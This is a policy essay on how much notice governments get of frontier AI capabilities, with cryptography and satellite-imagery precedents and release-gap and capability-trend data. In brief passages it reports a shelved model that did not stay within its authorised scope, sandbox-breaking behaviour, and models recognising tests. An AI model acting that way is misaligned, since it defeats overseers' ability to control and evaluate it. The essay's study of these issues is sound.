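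The best-known use of the Sputnik comparison came in January 2025, when the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". R1 was an open-weight model, released that month by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that solved problems by reasoning at length. DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as o1, a leading OpenAI model, and people took its low reported costs as a sign that American companies were overspending. The chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

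Like Sputnik in 1957, DeepSeek's R1 shocked people who had not been following the subject. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024, and in December it had published the underlying model with a detailed technical report.

The Sputnik comparison holds less well for the technology. The Soviets reached orbit first, whereas DeepSeek matched a model that an American company had already released. Americans could pick up Sputnik's radio signal but had to guess about the rocket that launched it, while anyone could download R1, test it and build on it. Inspecting OpenAI would not have revealed what DeepSeek was building, but officials who knew about American companies' unreleased models could have judged better how far behind DeepSeek still was.

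## What happened when private technology ran ahead of governments?

DARPA learned about research early because it funded the work. Public-key cryptography and commercial satellite imagery, however, reached the public through universities and companies that intelligence agencies did not control, although the agencies had long treated both fields as their own. Neither case matches frontier AI exactly, because governments secretly had both capabilities first. The cases are therefore better evidence of what happens when a capability spreads than when officials do not know it exists.

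### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key in advance. The key is the secret setting that both scrambles and unscrambles a message. Governments could send keys by courier, but strangers who wanted to do business over a computer network could not.

In public-key cryptography each person has two keys. She publishes one, which anyone can use to scramble a message to her, and keeps the other, which unscrambles it. With very small numbers, the RSA method works like this:

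1. Alice picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 along with a second number, 3.
2. She works out a private number, 7. For this she needs the two primes, because (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and 7 is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by 3 and divides by 20.
3. Bob wants to send her the number 4. He raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
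4. Alice raises 31 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which is Bob's message.

An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31, and can easily split 33 into 3 and 11 to find Alice's private number. But real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to split their product in a useful time.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was the first to have the general idea of public-key encryption. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), he was inspired by a wartime proposal from an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories. The person receiving a call would add noise to the line to drown out the caller's voice for anyone listening in, then subtract the noise, which only he knew. The caller needed no secret. In 1970 Ellis argued that digital messages could in principle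 be protected the same way, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973 that was essentially RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept the technique, which it called "non-secret encryption," from the public.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976, along with Williamson's method, which they had discovered independently. They also proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, named after their initials. Most everyday internet security now rests on this work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, when it posted online the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Diffie accepted the claim, according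 to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

GCHQ therefore knew of the idea six years before the public did, and of the RSA method nearly four years before. It made little use of either, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. It also could not tell from its own work when outsiders would find the method. Ellis's result was a reason to expect that they would, since academics could do the same mathematics, but there is little sign that anyone in London or Washington planned for the public to have strong codes. The spread of the technique surprised governments even though they already knew of the invention.

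Officials who test an unreleased AI model similarly learn that a capability is possible, but not when a rival company or the developer of an open-weight model will reach it.

### From secrecy orders to the Clipper chip

In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to the professional body for electrical engineers, warning that papers at its coming symposium, including work by Hellman's group, might break arms export law. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work and pointed to a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and Hellman presented his students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers. The students stood beside him and said nothing, according to his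 account in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*.

Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which research he should avoid, and they would not tell him. A list of sensitive topics would have revealed what worried the agency, but without one, a researcher who wanted to cooperate could not. The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 could similarly leave an AI company guessing unless officials brief the company on it.

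The NSA then turned to patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order in the spring of 1978 for an encryption device. Carl Nicolai received one for a device that scrambled speech. A declassified NSA history, quoted in Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, shows that the agency's staff disagreed about Nicolai's order. The research staff and the staff who protected American communications opposed secrecy. One senior official wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The staff who intercepted foreign communications wanted the order, and they prevailed.

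Nicolai's group took the story to the journal *Science*, which published it in September 1978, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The publicity led the government to withdraw both orders within months. Getting them withdrawn through the courts would have been difficult, since a U.S. Congress report on invention secrecy found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

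Inman then asked researchers to submit their papers to the NSA voluntarily before publishing them, and warned that the agency would otherwise have to resort to legal action, as *Moths to the Flame* relates. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers try the voluntary review. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in papers, and the arrangement let the agency see work early without a public fight. But the agency had little power to stop a paper it disliked. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish one by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, but a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. Who should see a cryptographic result first is an open question again, after the discoveries that AI laboratories disclosed in late 2026.

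By then the main dispute was about encryption products. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s companies could freely export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used a network of university computers to find such a key in three and a half hours. Anyone abroad could already get a stronger program, PGP, which Philip Zimmermann had released for free in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges.

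In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and they had little reason to, since other products offered strong encryption without giving the government a key. The government moved most encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining export limits in 2000.

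Efforts to stop publication failed, usually within months. Controls on products were more effective, because large software companies obeyed the law and found it costly to maintain a weak version for foreigners and a strong one for Americans. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes an agency that delayed civilian cryptography until the mid-1990s and then began to help private companies secure their networks. The delay was useful to the NSA, which could read more foreign traffic, but it left American companies with weaker protection against other spies. The change of policy was also incomplete, since in the 2000s the agency promoted a cryptographic standard that was insecure, at least against the NSA itself.

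The useful adaptation began about 25 years after Ellis's paper and nearly 20 years after the idea became public. Lack of knowledge cannot explain so long a delay. The NSA was slow to help defenders because part of its job was to read other people's messages, and strong civilian encryption made that harder. A government that learns of an AI model's hacking skill may face the same conflict, because its spies could use that skill against the software its defenders want to repair.

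### Commercial satellite imagery

American and Soviet spy satellites began photographing the world in the early 1960s. Private companies followed later, under a licensing system. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 gave this task to the Secretary of Commerce for satellites that observe the Earth, as NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2019) explains. NOAA, the Commerce Department's weather and oceans agency, runs the system. A company must describe its satellite and obtain a licence before launching it.

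In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive that opened the way for American companies to sell sharp satellite images worldwide. It favoured licences for systems no better than those that foreigners already sold or planned to sell. In exchange, companies accepted "shutter control", the government's power to stop them from collecting or distributing images of an area during a crisis.

In April 1994 the US government licensed Ikonos, a satellite that could distinguish objects about one metre across. It reached orbit in September 1999, so officials had more than five years to prepare. They would have learned of the project even without licensing, since a company can hardly raise hundreds of millions of dollars for a satellite in secret. But the application gave them exact specifications, and the licence gave them legal authority over the company before it had sold any images.

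Shutter control faced a constitutional objection. American courts almost never let the government forbid publication in advance, and an association of broadcast news directors promised to sue the first time officials used the power, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency avoided the lawsuit by buying exclusive rights to every Ikonos image of the war zone. Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* put the price at $1,912,500 a month. The contract forbade the seller to "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else, and the agency paid another $20 per square kilometre for those it received, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence.

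The Pentagon thought its own satellites took far better pictures. Lumpkin (2001), in *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone*, noted that the purchase gave it another source of images of the country and kept everyone else from seeing the commercial ones. In November the agency extended the deal, which kept the images from the public until at least 5 January 2002. UPI (2001) called this "checkbook shutter control".

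The purchase worked because no other company was yet selling images as sharp as those from Ikonos. Dawn's *Pentagon blocks news pictures to media* reported that French, Indian and Israeli companies sold less sharp ones. A second American company had just launched a better satellite, but it would not deliver pictures until February, and the company was willing to sell the Pentagon all its images of Afghanistan. For three months, the government could therefore buy up the whole market for the sharpest commercial images for about the price of a few missiles.

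Foreign competition gradually removed that option. More than 250 non-American systems had started or would soon start operating by the time NOAA rewrote its rules in May 2020, according to the National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing*. The new rules sort satellites by what customers can buy elsewhere. The definitions, from NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021), are these:

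- Tier 1 is for a satellite whose data is substantially the same as data that customers can get from sources outside the American licensing system, such as foreign companies.
- Tier 2 is for a satellite whose data is substantially the same as data that only other American licensees sell.
- Tier 3 is for a satellite whose data nobody else sells.

Tier 1 satellites have few restrictions because there was little to gain by limiting them, according to The Space Review. Shutter control applies to the other two tiers, and NOAA could also place temporary limits on Tier 3 satellites, normally for no more than three years. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that NOAA lifted a set of those limits in August 2023, which let the companies sell what their satellites could collect. The rules bar the government from adding conditions after issuing a licence, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce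 Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*.

Early knowledge helped more here than it had in cryptography. Officials knew what each company planned, imposed limits while limits could still have an effect, and lifted them as foreign companies caught up. Officials also had an incentive that the NSA had lacked, because the armed forces wanted to buy the pictures.

### Requests in place of orders

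Officials have since found ways to restrict images without using the licence. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it provided through a government system. That same year, the US government accused a Chinese company of supplying images that helped Yemen's Houthi movement target American warships. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* found that the European Union's free images of the Red Sea had deteriorated, and an expert suggested that the EU wanted to prevent similar attacks.

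The largest test came in 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran. In March, Planet Labs, a California company with more than 200 satellites, delayed new images of the Gulf by four days. A week later, it extended the delay to two weeks and expanded the area to include all of Iran. The company said it had consulted experts inside and outside government but made the decision itself. Vantor, its main American competitor, restricted who could order or buy images of parts of the region and also said no government had required this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

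On 4 April, Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region taken since 9 March because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, as Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026) reported. Vantor said the government had not contacted it, according to The American Bazaar's *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (2026). The Pentagon would not comment. Planet described its compliance as voluntary in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

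The government gave no order, so there was none to challenge in court. Planet was formally free to refuse, though the US government is one of its largest customers. The White House also asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and outsiders again could not judge how free the company was to refuse.

The restrictions probably did not hurt Iran much. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Iran had its own sources of satellite data and that there was no evidence of Iranian forces using images from any American vendor, though outsiders would struggle to detect such use. ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* reported that European companies soon began to supply images that the Americans were withholding. Chinese companies can also photograph the same bases.

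The public lost more. Commercial images had shown more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted, as well as strikes on Iranian schools and homes, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), an account of a *New York Times* report. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, said in *It probably will start a precedent* that the policy seemed to affect Americans' ability to understand the war more than it affected the battlefield.

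The length of the delay matters because an attacker who wants to hit aircraft on a runway needs a picture from the last few hours, while a reporter checking whether a missile hit a school can usually wait two weeks. Planet's first measures therefore kept little from the public, whatever protection they offered. The indefinite ban that followed added little protection, because buildings do not move and Iran already knew where the bases were.

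Restrictions also outlasted their original reason. In July, Planet restored images of nearly 800 sites in Iran but kept its limits on most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon and Gaza, according to a BBC report relayed by LB.ua's *BBC* (2026). Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reported that the EU agreed that month to delay its own images of the Gulf by 24 hours. Two weeks later the EU declared the decision void. But in late October the investigative group Bellingcat found that images of Gaza and the Israeli coast had been arriving more than a day late since March. The European Commission then confirmed that it was restricting some images but would not say where, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*. By November the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National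 Intelligence for a plan to regulate the companies that hold government contracts.

### Ideas, services and AI models

| | Public-key cryptography | Commercial satellite imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew first | GCHQ, in secret, from 1970 | American and Soviet intelligence, from the early 1960s |
| How the government learned that outsiders had it | Publications, conference programmes and patent applications | Licence applications |
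| How much notice it had | Years of knowing the idea, but almost no notice of its publication | More than five years in the case of Ikonos |
| What it did with the notice | Little until publication, then tried to stop it | Wrote limits into licences and became a major customer |
| Whether control lasted | Months for papers and patents, until about 2000 for exported products | About three months over Afghanistan; in 2026, over American companies but not foreign ones |

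Much of the difference in the last row comes from what people were trying to control. Cryptographers published an idea, which no agency could take back once someone had read the paper, while satellite companies sell a service and can stop delivering new pictures at any time. An AI company that offers access to a model through its own interface can also cut that access off. Open weights, like Diffie and Hellman's paper, can't be taken back once they are published, so officials who want time to prepare for an open-weight model have to get it before publication.

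Licensing seems to offer a way to get that time, but its best precedent, the satellite case, carries over only in part. Engineers can calculate how sharp a satellite's pictures will be from its telescope design and orbital height, so NOAA knew from an application what the public would be able to buy. An AI developer can forecast roughly how well a larger model will perform overall, but often discovers particular skills only after training. Officials would learn from a licence application filed before training that a powerful model was coming and perhaps when, but they would still have to test the finished model to find out whether it could break into a power company's network.

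NOAA's tiers could be a more useful model for AI than the licence itself. Officials could tightly limit an AI model while nobody else offers its capabilities, then lift the limits once a foreign or open-weight model catches up, because the limits would then mostly hurt the domestic company and its customers. Officials would need to know what American laboratories and everyone else have, and they would have to work quickly. NOAA gave itself up to three years, but under such a rule OpenAI's o1 would have left the strictest tier only four months after its preview, when DeepSeek released R1.

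## How far ahead of public releases are the models inside the laboratories?

Nobody outside an AI laboratory can say how far its best model is ahead of its products as confidently as NOAA could tell from a licence application what a satellite company would be able to sell. This is because laboratories seldom publish the date on which they finish training a model. For many recent models, outsiders know only the latest possible date for the end of training, such as the day the company first mentioned the model or showed it to someone. Where the table gives a gap as "at least", one end is uncertain and the true gap is probably longer.

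| Model | Earliest known date inside the laboratory | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026, first internal use | None; Fable 5, a later version with safeguards, followed in June 2026 | At least 3½ months to Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Late July 2026, demonstration to officials | 3 September 2026 for selected organisations, subscribers soon after | At least 5 weeks |
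| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By 28 September 2026, when the press reported its shelving | None | No end date |
| The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts | By September 2026, when OpenAI announced a result from it | None known | No end date |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | July 2026, end of training | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 3 months |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | August–September 2026, end of training | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 1 month |
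| Model 4 (Anthropic) | September–October 2026, end of training | None by 5 November 2026 | At least a few days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Before 9 November 2026, use by Anthropic's engineers | 9 November 2026 for Fable 5.2; Mythos 5.2 only for vetted organisations | Unknown |

The dates for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview come from the companies' system cards. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. It released the successor in two forms: Fable 5 for everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, without those safeguards. The company has kept this arrangement through *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The gap was therefore still open in November 2026 for the hacking skill that first worried Anthropic, at least for people the company had not vetted.

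The gap for Astra may be much longer than five weeks. Sam Altman showed the model to policymakers and regulators in Washington in the last week of July, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，OpenAI全新模型Astra曝光* (2026), which relayed a report from The Information. By 1 August, OpenAI had credited ten new mathematical results to an internal version of Astra, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May. If that model was an early Astra, as some outsiders guessed, the gap was more than three months.

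The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* takes the dates for Models 2, 3 and 4 from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR's report, may be one of these three models. METR also listed a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

These gaps limit how much notice a government can get, because even with perfect access to a laboratory, officials cannot test a model before it exists. In the hypothetical example where a defence takes six months and hostile use begins two months after release, officials needed at least four months' notice before release. Of the publicly released models in the table, only GPT-4 certainly had a gap that long.

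### What lengthens and shortens the gap

Safety work accounts for part of the gap. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add tests after deciding that the model's cyber capabilities could reach the "critical" level in its own safety rules, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators authorised in internal tests. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had also delayed training its next model from November to January. The pause in releases lengthens the gap, but the delay in training does not, because the laboratory does not have the new model either until it is trained.

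The computing power a model needs can also lengthen the gap. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that leaked material described Mythos Preview as part of a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's previous ones. A larger model generally needs more chips for every answer, so a company short of chips may keep it for staff and a few partners until it can run the model with fewer.

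Companies have another reason to hold back a model if it is useful for AI research, but they do not always do so. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI was willing to sell access to any subscriber, including people who work for its rivals.

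Competition probably explains some of that willingness. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came eight days after Fable 5.2, and that OpenAI advertised it as better on a test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If one laboratory holds a model back for half a year, a rival may release the same capability in the meantime, and a government that had inspected only the first laboratory would have expected that capability to become public later than it did.

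Outsiders learn sooner that a model exists when it is announced or leaked, though neither brings its release forward. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems, and news of the Astra demonstration reached the press within days. But companies disclose selectively. Willison pointed out that OpenAI gave the cost of each of Astra's ten results, under $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Outsiders can learn a good deal about an unreleased model's mathematical ability from the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October, but almost nothing about its hacking ability.

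### Using unreleased models to build the next ones

In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would deploy their most advanced future systems internally first, and that this was a key source of both benefits and risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made the related point in January 2025 that testing before release suits cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but an AI model can do harm before it has any customers.

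Both were partly forecasts, and the companies have since published figures. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude also writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its systems. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans still had to help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

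The companies measured all this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast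 since October 2025 as before. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

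Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic supplied the data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

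Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model told METR in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That may seem hard to reconcile with a mere doubling of progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this study, explained roughly how both could be true:

1. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
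2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much.

The similarity between 10 and 12 is only weak confirmation, because Cotra calls the first number very uncertain and the second comes from people estimating their own productivity.

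When progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months means a larger lead in capability. At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead over public models is equivalent to a lead of nearly six months before October 2025. On Anthropic's index, Model 4 scored 178.6 and the public model Opus 5.5 scored 174.5, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). Progress can also come in jumps. Forecasting AI Futures estimated that Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months, though it warned that Anthropic may tune its models to its own benchmarks.

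When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study a model before it helps build the next one. A wait that long would also give government testers a fixed period for their work.

### What makes a capability decisive?

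The first premise holds only if laboratories are first to develop a specific capability that would defeat current defences if someone likely to use it obtained it. A few more points on a general index do not show that any defence would fail. OpenAI's "critical" cyber level comes close to defining such a capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra says that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

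Military history gives reason to doubt that the technology itself decides much. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but Japan massed six carriers against Pearl Harbor in 1941. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that an innovation's effect depends on which armed forces can pay for it and reorganise themselves around it. Danzig made much the same point about AI and the American services. If they are right, learning that a powerful unreleased model exists is of little use to officials until they also know who could use it and how quickly.

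This argument is weaker when the model supplies the skill. Japan needed years to train its carrier crews, but someone who obtains a model that works without step-by-step guidance also obtains much of the expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect most organisations to adopt AI slowly, accept that attackers can skip much of that process. But an attacker still needs the "right tools and access" mentioned in OpenAI's statement, and probably a way around the model's safeguards.

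The laboratories' lead is also larger than the release dates suggest, because staff have built their work around their models and can run them with far more computing power than customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford put the difference loosely at 10,000 times in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi. A thief who copied the model would not get the computers or the working habits, and so might be able to do much less with it than officials had seen in a demonstration.

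The clearest recent candidate for a decisive capability is in cryptography. Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems that encryption relies on. Scripps News reported that, days later, the NSA said discoveries by leading AI companies affected the security of some cryptographic systems in use and urged organisations to move to newer standards. This fits the first premise, because knowledge that mattered for defence came from models the public could not use. But American agencies judged that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, and Anthropic said nobody could use its findings in a practical attack. The discovery gave officials reason to speed up a change they already wanted, but it had not defeated existing defences.

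### What developers do not know about their own models

A model can have an ability for some time before anyone notices. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems given to an existing OpenAI model. Its accuracy on one set of problems rose from about 18 per cent to 79 per cent without retraining.

Money and persistence can have a similar effect. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 2026, but the company didn't publish the cryptographic weaknesses it had found with the model until late July. According to Willison, Anthropic spent $100,000 on the work and told the model in its prompts that the company was not looking for "low hanging fruit". Anthropic may have known about the weaknesses much earlier, since it may have spent some of those five months checking the results and warning people. Still, a government tester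 with a small budget in March would probably have missed them.

Anthropic may also have been late to recognise how much its models were speeding up its research. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe the models had doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it already had. Outsiders did no better at judging the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at METR, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

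Tests are also less informative when a model can recognise them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. Anthropic was concerned about behaviour, not skill, but a model that can tell a test from real work might also perform worse on the test. Government testers would face the same difficulty as Anthropic's staff.

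## Could governments prepare from public evidence alone?

Officials without access to AI laboratories can still track how quickly released models improve, because independent groups test them and publish the results. This gives sceptics a strong objection to the national security argument. If capability rises along a steady public trend, a planner can extend the trend by a year or two, estimate what attackers will be able to do, and start building defences that would help against any capable attacker. Seeing an unreleased model early would then add little. The objection holds only if the trend is accurate enough to plan by and the defences do not depend on the details of the attack.

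### The time-horizon trend

The best-known public trend comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is one half. If horizons double at a steady rate, a planner can project them:

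future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

A four-hour horizon that doubled every four months would reach 4 × 2³ = 32 hours after a year.

Simple projection has done well, and for 2026 it would have been more accurate than expecting growth in METR's time horizons to slow that year. Early in 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. According to Faisal (2026), who relayed a report from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's November 2026 update gave the same doubling time.

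For part of the year, though, METR could not reliably measure the best models. It had already noted in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its tests contained few tasks the latest models failed. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it did not add much longer tasks until 20 November, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A planner could extend the earlier trend line through those six months but could not check it against the newest models. METR also publishes a model's time horizon only after the model's release, and a measurement takes at least a week or two, so the chart always trails what the laboratories have.

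The pace of the trend is more reliable than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however he handled the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent pace. A planner's estimate of when models will reach a given level could therefore be off by about four months either way, which is as much notice as officials needed in the earlier example of a six-month defence.

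Equal steps along the trend may not be equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A single trend line therefore combines a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 with a much harder one from 30 minutes to five hours.

### The break in the cyber trend

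Public trends were least reliable for cyberattacks, where defenders probably needed them most. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, a stricter measure than METR's headline figure. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, but it did not publish the new figure until May. By then it had tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which "substantially exceeded both" trends.

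Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes. A planner projecting one year ahead from there would have got:

doubling every 8 months: 16 × 2^(12 ÷ 8) = 45 minutes

doubling every 4.7 months: 16 × 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) = 94 minutes

Less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt, each of which would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to determine the model's time horizon, and AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Either way, a planner who had relied on the projection would have prepared for a much weaker attacker.

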